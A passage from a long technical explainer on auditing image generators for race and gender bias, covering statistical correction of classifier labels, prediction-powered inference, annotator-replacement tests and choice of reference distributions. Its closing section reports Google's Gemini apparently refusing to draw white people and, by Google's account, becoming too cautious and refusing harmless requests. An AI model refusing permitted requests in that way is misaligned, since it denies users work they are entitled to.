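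Dividing by 0.3 also makes random error 3.3 times larger. Yamani and Baslyman had 95 images for each occupation. With that many images, the margin of error is about 8.5 points for the observed difference and about 28 points for the corrected one. The corrected Middle Eastern share would be negative in roughly one audit in five. The usual remedy is to set negative shares to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does, but the estimate remains imprecise.

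If the classifier labelled both the Latino and Middle Eastern groups as 45% Latino, 45% Middle Eastern and 10% white, the observed difference between their shares would average zero whatever the true shares were. No calculation could then recover each group's share, although their combined share would still be measurable. With only two groups, the same problem arises as h − e, known as Youden's J, approaches zero. J equals the sum of the two groups' hit rates minus 1.

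### From corrected shares to a diversity score

To correct a diversity score, the auditor corrects the category shares and recalculates the score from them. In one of Teo and colleagues' tests, 90% of a set of real photographs showed people with black hair. The classifier was about 88% accurate for both categories and labelled 80.3% of the photographs as black hair. That share gives a diversity score of 0.82 when compared with equal shares, but the true score is 0.69. Yamani and Baslyman's threshold was 0.70, so the labelling errors would have turned a fail into a pass. Correcting the share to 89.9% brings the score back to 0.69.

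The effect is smaller when the groups are nearly balanced, because the score changes slowly there. StyleGAN2's gender score is 0.98 with the classifier's labels and 0.96 with human labels. In the six-race example, the observed score of 0.72 is almost the same as the true 0.73, even though the observed Latino and Middle Eastern shares are badly wrong.

Correction can also make a score less accurate, because it magnifies the random error that already lowers scores from small samples. With only 95 images, the corrected score in the six-race example would probably be less accurate than the uncorrected one.

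Labelling errors can also make a balanced set look skewed. Zhang and colleagues' ITI-GEN method learns additions to a prompt from reference pictures, so that half the images should have an attribute and half should not. In *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"*, Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues (2024) generated 208 images for each of 40 attributes and labelled them with CLIP. They found CLIP unreliable and also labelled images for 13 of the attributes by hand. The table gives the KL divergence from an even split for three of these attributes, along with the split and the diversity score it implies.

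| Attribute | KL, CLIP | KL, by hand | Split, CLIP | Split, by hand | Score, CLIP | Score, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 0.232 | 0.020 | 17:83 | 40:60 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Moustache | 0.281 | 0.000 | 14:86 | 50:50 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Heavy make-up | 0.045 | 0.113 | 35:65 | 27:73 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

CLIP's labels overstated the imbalance for ten of the 13 attributes and understated it for two. For gender, both methods found an even split. An auditor therefore cannot assume that labelling errors always push the score in the same direction.

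Sampling may explain some of the gap for black hair, but chance is unlikely to explain all 23 percentage points. The hand-labelled split is exactly 40:60, which is impossible with 208 images, so the hand labels probably cover a different number of images.

### Whether error rates carry over to new images

The correction is only as accurate as the hit rates, which auditors often measure on different images from the ones they are auditing. In Teo and colleagues' tests, the classifiers' hit rates on real photographs were within about 2 percentage points of those on generated faces. This was an easy case, because the face generators were trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs used to measure the hit rates. CLIP's hit rates also carried over well to Stable Diffusion, but the test used only prompts for a photo of a face.

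Hit rates can vary much more than this. In Doh and colleagues' test without adjectives, DeepFace's hit rates were 51.1% for women and 99.6% for men on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but 76.5% for women and 100% for men on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Suppose these are the true hit rates, and the newer model draws equal numbers of men and women. DeepFace would label 38% of the people as women. An auditor who corrected that figure with the older model's hit rates would get (0.3825 − 0.004) / (0.511 − 0.004), or 75%. Since the true share is 50%, the correction would turn an underestimate of about 12 percentage points into an overestimate of about 25.

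A newer judge may still have this problem. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared images from a generator fine-tuned by reinforcement learning with images chosen as the best of 16 attempts. Among images that people had judged correct, one vision-language judge passed a larger share of the fine-tuned generator's images, by up to 8.5 percentage points, when the prompts mentioned colours. Another judge showed a gap of 7.2 points on the other prompts, while a third never showed a gap of more than 2. These judges checked whether images matched their prompts and did not label race or gender, but an audit that compares two generators faces the same risk.

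*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that correcting two systems' scores with the same error rates can reverse their ranking. In one test, a language model graded biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but it scored 12.7 points lower in the raw grades. After both models' scores were corrected with one shared set of error rates, Gemma was 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference, with confidence intervals.

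### Prediction-powered inference

An auditor can avoid borrowing error rates by hand-labelling a random sample of the images under audit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a simple way to use such a sample:

Corrected share = classifier's share in the large set − average error in the hand-labelled sample

For the share of women, the error is −1 when the classifier labels a woman as a man, +1 when it labels a man as a woman, and 0 when it is right. The 95% margin of error is:

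1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the classifier's labels / N)

Here n is the number of hand-labelled images and N is the number labelled only by the classifier.

Suppose ResNet-18 labels 10,000 generated faces, 61.4% of them as women. People label 400 more faces, drawn at random from the same source, without seeing the classifier's labels. They find that the classifier labelled 14 women as men and 2 men as women. The average error is (2 − 14) / 400, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected share of women is 64.4%.

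The variance is 0.039 for the errors and 0.237 for the classifier's labels, which gives a margin of 2.2 points and an interval from 62.2% to 66.6%. The corresponding diversity score is between 0.95 and 0.97. The 400 hand labels alone would give a margin of 4.7 points, and matching the narrower interval without the classifier would take about 1,900 hand labels.

This method works for any number of groups without a confusion matrix. The auditor corrects each race's share separately, and the corrected shares still add up to 100%. A poor classifier makes the interval wider but does not bias the estimate. However, the hand-labelled images must be a random sample, so an auditor cannot label only the doubtful ones and treat them as typical. The method also relies on the human labels being correct, so it does not remove any bias the annotators share.

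If the classifier is bad enough, the basic method can be less precise than the hand labels alone. A later version, PPI++, prevents this by adjusting how much the classifier counts:

Corrected share = hand-labelled share + λ × (classifier's share in the large set − classifier's share in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. The auditor chooses the value that minimises the variance, which is close to 0 for a classifier that barely separates the groups.

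The next table compares the methods for two classifiers, each with 400 hand labels and 10,000 other images. The strong classifier has ResNet-18's hit rates on faces like StyleGAN2's. The weak one has DeepFace's hit rates on Stable Diffusion 2.1, applied to a balanced set of images. The margins, in percentage points, come from the formulas.

| | Strong classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True share of women | 64.2% | 50.0% |
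| Classifier's share of women | 61.4% | 25.8% |
| Margin, hand labels alone | ±4.7 | ±4.9 |
| Margin, hit-rate correction | ±2.3 | ±7.1 |
| Margin, original method | ±2.2 | ±4.3 |
| Margin, PPI++ | ±2.1 | ±4.0 |

With the strong classifier, all three corrections work about equally well. With the weak one, the hit-rate correction is less precise than using the hand labels alone, even though the hit rates come from the right images. PPI++ is a little better than the hand labels alone.

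Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with two categories and large samples, the original method is at least as precise as the hit-rate correction, and PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as either. They also tested the methods on people's preferences between chatbot answers, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for a random 10% of comparisons. PPI++ gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the hit-rate correction. Each sample had fewer than 50 human labels, so even the PPI++ intervals were too wide to separate closely matched chatbots.

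PPI++ does not fully correct the errors of a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell outside the 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7.

Researchers have also begun to use these methods for planning. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference to compare automated metrics by how much human labelling they save. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) helps researchers choose sample sizes, and its case studies include one on medical images of skin.

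Scores for rare groups remain difficult to correct. The classifier labelled 0.7% of people in Gupta and Brown's Stable Diffusion images Indian, so a random sample of 400 would include only about three people with that label. An auditor could instead hand-label a larger fraction of the images that the classifier labels Indian, and give each one less weight to compensate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites versions of the method designed for stratified and non-uniform samples. The auditor would still need to hand-label some images from every other category to find Indian people whom the classifier had missed.

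## When an automated annotator can replace a human one

Statistical correction still needs people to label some of the images. Yamani and Baslyman make the stronger claim that automated scoring can replace human scoring for three of the four components they tested. The Spearman correlations between automated and human scores were 0.94 for diversity, 0.70 for relevance and 0.82 for the persona score, which measures the representation of age and gender. They exclude quality because their classifier was little better than guessing.

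A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it would be 1 even if every automated score were half the human one. An audit usually also needs the automated scores to be at about the right level, lead to the same pass or fail verdict as the human scores, and show the same groups doing worst. The 2024 results look much weaker on these three tests than one would expect from the correlations.

### Diversity scores side by side

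The table compares the diversity scores from DeepFace's labels with those from the human-corrected labels. The pass mark was 0.70.

| Occupation | Automated | Human-corrected | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 0.805 | 0.879 | −0.074 | Both pass |
| Lawyer | 0.760 | 0.817 | −0.057 | Both pass |
| Baker | 0.712 | 0.635 | +0.077 | **Automated passes, human fails** |
| Doctor | 0.651 | 0.560 | +0.091 | Both fail |
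| Software developer | 0.504 | 0.453 | +0.051 | Both fail |
| Secretary | 0.477 | 0.492 | −0.015 | Both fail |

The two rankings differ only in the order of software developers and secretaries. With n occupations, and d as the difference between an occupation's two ranks, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) = 0.943

So a correlation of 0.94 means that the automated and human rankings of the six occupations differ by one swap. Agreement this close is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only 6 of the 720 possible orderings would match the human ranking at least as well. But six occupations are too few to measure the correlation precisely, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.99.

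The automated and human scores also agree less closely than the rankings do. They differ by 0.06 on average, but in both directions, so the differences largely cancel in the overall scores of 0.65 and 0.63. The automated scores cover a narrower range, which labelling errors can easily cause. Mislabelling a few white people makes a mostly white set look more varied, and labelling too many people white makes a mixed set look less varied.

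At the pass mark of 0.70, the baker images pass with automated labels but fail with human ones. At 0.65, the lowest pass mark that Yamani and Baslyman recommend, the result for doctors would also depend on which labels are used. Sample size adds to the uncertainty, because each score is based on about 95 images and a new batch of baker images could also have changed the result at 0.70. The true disagreement between human and automated labels is probably larger than the table shows, because the reviewer started from DeepFace's labels.

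The relevance correlation of 0.70 is weaker evidence that the automated measure can replace a human annotator. If it was calculated over the 36 combinations of race and occupation, its 95% interval is about 0.47 to 0.84. The human annotator rated bakers above average for relevance, but the automated measure did not. Yamani and Baslyman recommend the automated measure mainly for non-critical uses.

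### How a high correlation can hide a reversal between groups

Black and white people ranked last for persona scores with automated labels, but Indian and Middle Eastern people ranked last with human-corrected ones. An auditor who trusted the automated scores would have looked for the problem in the wrong groups, despite the correlation of 0.82.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Here, the automated labels reverse the order of the two groups in every occupation.

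| | Cashier | Doctor | Developer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, human labels | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Group B, human labels | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Group A, automated labels | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Group B, automated labels | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The Spearman correlation across the six pairs of scores is 0.83, even though the automated labels are wrong about the groups every time. Scores differ far more between occupations than between groups, so the correlation mostly reflects agreement about occupations, while an audit of racial bias is about the smaller differences between groups.

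Yamani and Baslyman average the persona scores with relevance, which hides the reversal. The combined scores from automated and human labels correlate at 0.79, and the same three groups pass with either set. An auditor who compared only the final verdicts would have concluded that the automated labels worked well.

The persona score is also unusually sensitive to gender errors. When DeepFace alone labelled gender, the Pearson correlation between automated and human-corrected scores was only 0.41. Using GIT's captions before DeepFace raised it to 0.80 or 0.88 (Yamani and Baslyman give both figures). Mislabelling one man as a woman in an all-male set of 15 raises the persona score from about 0.46 to about 0.6, but raises the share of women by only 7 percentage points. An annotator can therefore be accurate enough for one score but not for another.

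### Comparing personas with real people

The correlation between the persona scores and the survey of Middle Eastern respondents is also 0.82, and Yamani and Baslyman again take this as evidence that a model-based approach can replace people. But these persona scores used human-corrected labels, so the comparison tests whether simulated users can stand in for real ones and does not test automated labelling.

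| Occupation | Survey | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Secretary | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Software developer | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Baker | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Lawyer | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The survey average is 0.28, about half the persona average of 0.55. The respondents' gender mix may explain the gap. Even so, with any relevance score between 0.55 and 0.82, the Middle Eastern images would pass the inclusion threshold using the persona average and fail it using the survey average.

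The agreement in ranking also depends heavily on cashiers, the only occupation in which Middle Eastern women appeared regularly. The Pearson correlation is 0.94 with cashiers and 0.56 without them. The personas clearly picked out cashiers, but they gave four of the other five occupations almost identical scores, which provide little basis for ranking.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Whether a correlation such as 0.82 is good enough depends on how well a second human annotator would have done, since people also disagree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with individual human annotators. The model can replace one of them if it matches the rest of the group about as well as a typical member does.

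The test needs at least three people who label the same images independently, and usually 50 to 100 images. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each image, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the model, and how many agree with the person left out.
3. Calculate the share of images on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
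4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. This is separate from the parity tolerance, which uses the same symbol.
5. Repeat for every annotator, adjusting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the time and money that a model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

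Suppose three people and a model label the race of 100 generated doctors. The model matches the other two people better than annotator A does on 8 images, A matches them better on 12, and they tie on 80. The model therefore does at least as well as A on 88% of images, and A does at least as well as the model on 92%. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5. The model passes with the allowance of 0.2 used for experts (p < 0.001) but fails with the 0.1 used for crowdworkers (p = 0.09). If the comparisons with the other two annotators give the same results, the same labels would let the model replace experts but not crowdworkers. With 300 images in the same proportions, it would also pass at 0.1.

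The allowance is therefore partly a judgement about costs, and an auditor should choose it before seeing the results. Calderon and colleagues also advise a smaller allowance when the annotators often disagree, since a model can look good because it is being compared with careless people.

In experiments with ten datasets and six models, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets. But results varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features of colour, but the models struggled with features of shape, such as irregular borders. An image audit should therefore test gender, race and age separately.

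The basic test can pass a useless annotator when one label dominates. Suppose all three human annotators agree that 92 of 100 generated pilots are men and 8 are women, and a model labels every image "man". The model ties with each annotator on 92 images and loses on 8. With the allowance for trained workers, it passes even though it identifies none of the women.

Calderon and colleagues fix this by weighting each image by the inverse of how common its majority label is. The 8 women then count as much in total as the 92 men. The model's share drops from 92% to 50%, while each annotator's stays at 100%, so the model fails. They found a real case of this problem in ratings of text summaries, where people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time and the model that passed had given similarly lopsided scores.

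The test can also be adapted for cases where only one expert's judgement counts, such as a representative chosen by a disability organisation. The auditor recruits several non-experts and tests whether the model or the non-experts come closer to the representative's ratings. If the model passes, it is only shown to be a better stand-in than those particular people, so recruits who rate poorly would make it look good.

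### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label many of the same images, but large labelling projects often split the work among dozens of people who each see only a few. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by testing how agreement changes when a model's label replaces one of the human labels on each image.

The test needs at least three human labels per image but does not need to know who gave them. Each round has four steps:

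1. Draw a random sample of the images, with replacement, and three human labels for each.
2. Calculate the human agreement, R_h, using Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one randomly chosen label on each image with the model's, and calculate the mixed agreement, R_m.
4. Calculate R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h).

The model passes if the result of the last step is above zero in at least 95% of several hundred rounds. The final term is a margin that lets disagreement grow by up to 10%. The margin is smaller for panels of more than three people, because replacing one label among many changes agreement less.

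The always-"man" model clearly fails this test. The three annotators agreed perfectly on the pilots, so the margin is zero, and replacing one of them with the model lowers alpha from 1 to 0.47.

The test is much stricter when human annotators agree closely. Suppose alpha is 0.98 for gender and 0.73 for race, similar to the kappas in *EquiSteer*. An automated annotator could then lower agreement by at most 0.002 on gender and 0.027 on race and still pass. A model that mislabelled the gender of 3% of faces would lower agreement by about 0.03 and fail, although it might be accurate enough for a diversity score.

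The test becomes too easy to pass when human annotators barely agree. In simulations, random labels started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. This excludes some judgements of image quality, such as those in one of their datasets, where people choosing between generated images had an agreement of 0.12.

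About 100 images are often enough to test whether an automated annotator can replace a human one. In simulations with four categories and a model better than the human annotators, the test accepted the model 88% of the time with 100 images and 98% of the time with 200. With two categories, it accepted such a model 82% of the time with 200 images, so a test of perceived gender needs more images. A model may therefore fail because it was tested on too few images.

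Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. If a model counts as passing when any of up to five prompting methods worked, the total rises to 95 cases, or 47%. This second figure is somewhat too high, because the best method was chosen using the same data as the test. An auditor should choose the prompt on separate images.

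Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. None of the 20 datasets covers the race, gender or age of generated people, so the 47% figure doesn't predict how models would do in image audits. The closest dataset covers facial expressions, where agreement among human annotators was 0.51. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as an annotator raised it to 0.54, while adding the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B lowered it to 0.28.

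One image dataset provides good evidence that the test tracks accuracy. The dataset came with independently established correct labels, and people got 94% of them right. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and all 36 less accurate combinations failed.

However, the two tests gave the same result in only 68 of 94 comparisons. On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test accepted nine models and the Alternative Annotator Test accepted none. An auditor who ran both tests and reported only the more favourable result could often justify a replacement that the other test rejects.

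### What a pass can miss

AltRA-Test pools labels from all annotators, so a model can pass by matching the largest group even if it disagrees with smaller ones. Its group-wise variant runs the test separately within each group. Omar and colleagues tried this variant on 123 people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations, dividing the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among the 22 Latino raters.

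The failures were narrow, and a good model is more likely to fail at least one test when there are 13. These failures are a reason to collect more ratings from Latino people, but only weak evidence that the models' ratings differ from theirs.

**Errors on particular groups of images.** The group-wise variant divides the people giving the labels, not the people shown in the images. An audit needs to check both, because a model can be accurate for men and unreliable for women, as DeepFace was. A simple way to check the second is to take the images that most annotators labelled as women and calculate how often the model agrees, then do the same for men and for each race. With 100 images of a group and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Running AltRA-Test on images of women alone would not work well, because chance-corrected agreement becomes unstable when almost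 every label is the same.

Testing an automated annotator by its agreement with human annotators can reward it for repeating their errors. If the human annotators assume that anyone in a headscarf is Middle Eastern, and the model labels images the same way, the test will count their agreement in the model's favour. Because a perceived attribute is whatever viewers perceive, one could argue that this isn't an error, but only if the annotators resemble the people who will see the images. Viewers elsewhere may not share the assumptions of annotators from one country.

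Human labels that start from a model's answers have a severe form of the same problem, so the 2024 labels could not support either test.

A model's labels can match people's labels as often as people's labels match one another's and still produce the wrong audit score, if the model consistently makes the same choice in ambiguous cases. Suppose half of a set of images clearly show white people, and 10% each clearly show Asian, Black and Indian people. The remaining 20% could show Latino or Middle Eastern people. Human annotators choose between the two labels at random, while the model labels all of these faces Latino.

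On each ambiguous face, the model's label matches any given person's half the time, as often as two people's labels match. The model would comfortably pass the Alternative Annotator Test with 100 images, and AltRA-Test with enough images. But people's labels give 10% Latino and 10% Middle Eastern, for a diversity score of 0.75, while the model's give 20% and 0%, for a score of 0.65. The text-to-image system therefore passes only with the human labels. An auditor has to compare the diversity scores as well as the labels.

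### When substitution is reasonable

Perceived gender is best suited to automated labelling, because people agree about it and the better models' labels closely match theirs on ordinary faces. The main risk is that errors are uneven across groups, so the auditor should check the labels for women separately, including women who are older, frowning or without make-up. Automated labelling is also suitable for age in broad bands, provided the auditor checks whether the model labels everyone as younger than human annotators do.

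Whether a model can replace human raters in labeling race depends on the categories. A good model can probably separate white, Black and Asian faces, but human raters often confuse Latino, Middle Eastern and Indian ones. Replacing those raters with a model would make the labels more consistent but not more meaningful.

To score relevance, a model can look for clothing and objects, but the auditor should test it on each occupation separately. For quality, the auditor should rely on people unless tests show that a model detects visible faults equally well in every group. The hardest judgement to automate is whether people feel represented, because that judgement is theirs to make. A model trained on a community's ratings can help screen new images, but members still need to check the results.

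Yamani and Baslyman recommend human review whenever the context is sensitive. For routine monitoring, sending only borderline cases to human annotators is a sensible compromise. In their study, labelling errors changed an occupation's diversity score by at most 0.09. With similar errors and a pass mark of 0.70, only scores between about 0.60 and 0.80 would need human labels. An auditor can't assume the same error range for another system, but could estimate it from a small human-labelled sample.

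Publicly judging a system fair or unfair calls for a stricter standard. For high-stakes uses, Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the model to beat more than half of the human annotators.

Replacement tests matter most when the audit uses individual labels, for example to remove badly drawn images or to train another model. An auditor who only needs each group's share of the images can still use a model that fails these tests by applying a statistical correction.

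A model that passes may still be unsuitable for recording how much viewers differ, because both tests reward it for giving the majority answer, which hides minority views. An equivalence variant of AltRA-Test also rejects models that make the panel agree too much, but it needs many more images. Even with 300, it accepted simulated models exactly as accurate as the human annotators only about half the time.

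### A validation protocol

Yamani and Baslyman advise checking automated labels on a small subset of the images, but do not say how. The two tests, together with the problems above, suggest the following procedure:

1. **Define the decision.** Write down the categories, the scores the audit will report, its thresholds, and the largest change in each score that labelling errors may cause. Choose the replacement test and its allowance now too.

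2. **Draw the sample.** Take images at random from those under audit, covering every system and type of prompt. Start with 100 to 200 for race and at least 300 for a two-category attribute such as gender. Then add extra images from groups that the model labels as rare, and keep these separate from the random sample, so that they do not distort the estimated shares.

3. **Collect human labels.** Have at least three people label each image independently, without seeing the model's answer or any group named in the prompt. They should resemble the audit's intended audience and be able to answer "unclear". Three labels on each of 300 images means 900 labels.

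4. **Check human agreement.** Calculate it for each attribute. If it is below 0.2, improve the instructions or merge categories before testing any model. If it stays low, report that people disagree instead of choosing a model to settle the question.

5. **Fix the model and prompt.** Compare candidates on a separate set of images, then make no further changes. Record the exact version of the model.

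6. **Run the replacement test for each attribute.** If the same people labelled all the images, either test will work. If different people labelled different images, use AltRA-Test. When one label dominates, use the weighted version of the Alternative Annotator Test.

7. **Compare error rates by group.** For each gender, race and age band, calculate how often the model matches the majority of annotators, with a margin of error. Look at which wrong labels it gives, and at images where people answered "unclear". If viewers' backgrounds are likely to affect the answer, repeat the comparison within each group of annotators.

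8. **Calculate the audit's scores twice.** Use the human labels and then the model's labels for the same random images. Compare the scores, the verdicts and the order of the groups, using bootstrapping to estimate how much the differences could vary. A high correlation cannot make up for a flipped verdict or a different worst-off group.

9. **Decide how to use the model.** If it passes the replacement test and the differences in the previous two steps are within the limits set at the start, it can label the remaining images alone. If its errors are measurable but too large, keep the human sample and correct the estimated shares. If it fails to recognise a group or an attribute, have people label those images.

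10. **Publish the evidence.** Report who the annotators were, how they were trained, how well they agreed, the chosen allowance and the results for every group. Release the human labels where privacy allows, so that others can repeat the comparison.

11. **Repeat after any change.** If the image generator, the judge or the type of prompt changes, label a fresh random sample of about 100 images, and run the full procedure again if the error rates have moved.

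## Reference distributions, thresholds and the final verdict

Yamani and Baslyman judge a system by comparing its scores with a series of thresholds. With six races, there are 19 conditions: one for diversity, six for inclusion and 12 for parity. A system must meet all of them to pass. The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 are below.

| Check | Requirement | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
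| Diversity | At least 0.70 overall | 0.63 (0.65 with automated labels) | Fail |
| Inclusion | Above 0.55 for every race | Only Asian, white and Latino images passed | Fail |
| Quality parity | Every race within 0.15 of the average | All within the tolerance | Pass |
| Inclusion parity | Every race within 0.15 of the average | Indian images outside the tolerance | Fail |

Yamani and Baslyman found no regulation to follow, so one of them chose the thresholds and the other reviewed them. They advise against going below 0.65 for diversity, 0.55 for inclusion or 0.20 for the parity tolerance. They probably meant 0.20 as a maximum, because a larger tolerance is more lenient and a minimum of 0.20 would rule out their own tolerance of 0.15.

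The diversity score of 0.63 comes from 532 images, so its margin of error is roughly 0.05 if the images are independent. Stable Diffusion 2.1 therefore falls clearly short of 0.70. With the recommended minimum of 0.65, the shortfall would be within the margin of error, and the automated score would just pass.

### What the thresholds allow

A diversity threshold of 0.70 is much stricter for race than for gender. With two genders and equal reference shares, a system passes even if 89% of the people it draws are men. With six races and equal reference shares, it fails if more than about 54% of the people are white and the rest are split equally among the other five races. An auditor who wants the same strictness for both attributes needs a different threshold for each.

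The parity tolerance of 0.15 has a similar problem, because it is 15% of a scale from 0 to 1 but only 7.5% of the annotator's quality scale from 1 to 3. If Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern people were the only groups, the system would fail on the annotator's original ratings, because images of Black people were rated 0.19 above the average. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, the same gap would be 0.10 and the system would pass.

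Inclusion scores run from 0 to 1, but each is the average of a persona score and a relevance score. If relevance is the same for every race, a gap of 0.30 in persona scores becomes a gap of 0.15 in inclusion scores, which passes the parity test. For example, five races could have persona scores of 0.80 while the sixth, for which the system draws only men, scores 0.46. The sixth is 0.28 below the average persona score, but only 0.14 below the average inclusion score, so the system still passes.

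An auditor can avoid both problems by first deciding what gap would matter to users, such as one more unusable image in every ten, and then converting that gap to each score's scale.

### Merging six races into two

We can work out from Yamani and Baslyman's published scores what would have happened if they had recorded only "white" and "non-white". Their overall total variation distance was 0.35, so the proportion of white people can have exceeded its one-sixth reference share by at most 35 percentage points, which means at most 52% of the people were white.

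If the reference is half white and half non-white, a system with 52% white people scores almost exactly 1, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 would pass easily. Even if the true share were well below 52%, the score would stay above 0.78, because white people were over-represented compared with one sixth.

It would also pass if the auditor kept the original shares, with one sixth for white people and five sixths for everyone else. The score would then rise from 0.63 to at least 0.72, because the merged score doesn't count the uneven shares among the other five races. Consistent reference shares are therefore not enough to make a merged score comparable with the original.

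More recent figures come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which gives the racial mix of people drawn by DALL·E 3 and its successor, 4o image generation, for prompts about one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". White people made up 90% of the people drawn by DALL·E 3 and 67% of those drawn by 4o. The table gives the diversity scores calculated from the published shares and shows how far the score can move.

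| Categories and reference | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven races, equal shares | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| White and non-white, equal shares | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| White and non-white, world population (11% white) | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| White and non-white, a country that is 60% white | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Both systems fail when the reference is the world population and pass when it is a country that is 60% white. 4o is more diverse than DALL·E 3 in every row, so these data support that ranking much better than they support any pass or fail verdict.

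### Changing the reference for doctors

The choice of reference also matters within a single occupation. According to Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*, Bloomberg found in 2023 that 7% of Stable Diffusion's images of doctors showed women, although women made up 39% of US doctors. In the NHS England data, women made up 53% of specialty doctors.

| Reference | Women in reference | Diversity score | Verdict at 0.70 |
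|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.64 | Fail |
| US doctors | 39% | 0.76 | **Pass** |
| Specialty doctors in England | 53% | 0.61 | Fail |

With the US workforce as the reference, the images pass even though women appear less than a fifth as often as they do in that workforce. If the auditor used 1 − TVD instead, the scores would be 0.57, 0.68 and 0.54, and the images would fail against all three references.

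Women are heavily under-represented whichever reference the auditor picks, so the auditor can report that finding without settling which reference is right. The choice matters much more for a system in which 45% of the people drawn are women, because they would be over-represented relative to the US workforce and under-represented relative to the English one.

### Who should decide the reference

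The best argument for giving each group an equal share of the images is that a neutral prompt gives no reason to favour any group, and that past exclusion from a job should not determine who appears in new pictures of it. Equal shares also require no outside data. The main difficulty is that what counts as equal depends on the auditor's list of categories. Asian people get one sixth of the images under Yamani and Baslyman's list, but two sevenths under OpenAI's, which separates East Asian from Southeast Asian people.

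A reference distribution that matches each group's actual share of the workforce or population avoids giving viewers a false picture of who does a job, and anyone can check it against published statistics. But the auditor has to choose a country and a year, and a user may be somewhere else. Matching actual shares can also preserve the effects of discrimination. If few women become pilots because they rarely see women pilots, a system that accurately shows few women helps keep their numbers low.

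Yamani and Baslyman take a position between these two. They use equal shares as the reference but allow others, provided the reference is not "more biased than the reality". This makes the actual shares a minimum for under-represented groups.

One option is to let the people affected choose the target shares. Mitchell and colleagues leave the target open and recommend that domain experts and a broad range of users consider it carefully. The best argument for this approach is that the right mix is a question of values, which statistics cannot settle. However, someone must decide who takes part and what to do when they disagree. A majority could choose a mix that almost excludes a minority, and scores would not be comparable between systems audited against different communities' choices.

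OpenAI says its data do not imply a single "correct" balance. It wants neutral prompts to eventually produce images suited to each user's location. This would help users who rarely see people from their own country, but it could make local minorities less visible. An audit of such a system would need to run the same prompts from several locations, with a separate reference distribution for each.

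Mitchell and colleagues also describe using a range instead of one exact target. The auditor sets a lower and an upper bound for each group, and the system passes if every group's share falls within its bounds. For women doctors, the bounds could be 39% and 53%, the lowest and highest of the three references above. The system that draws 45% women would pass, and the one that draws 7% would fail.

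### When more diversity is less accurate

All of these reference distributions assume that the prompt leaves the person's race or gender open. Some prompts determine race or gender without naming a group, and Google's Gemini app failed to account for this.

In February 2024, Google launched a feature in Gemini that could generate images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings outraged many users, as did the system's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped generating images of people about three weeks after the launch. According to Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing.

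In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people for prompts such as "football players", but had not accounted for prompts that clearly should not show a range. He wrote that Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

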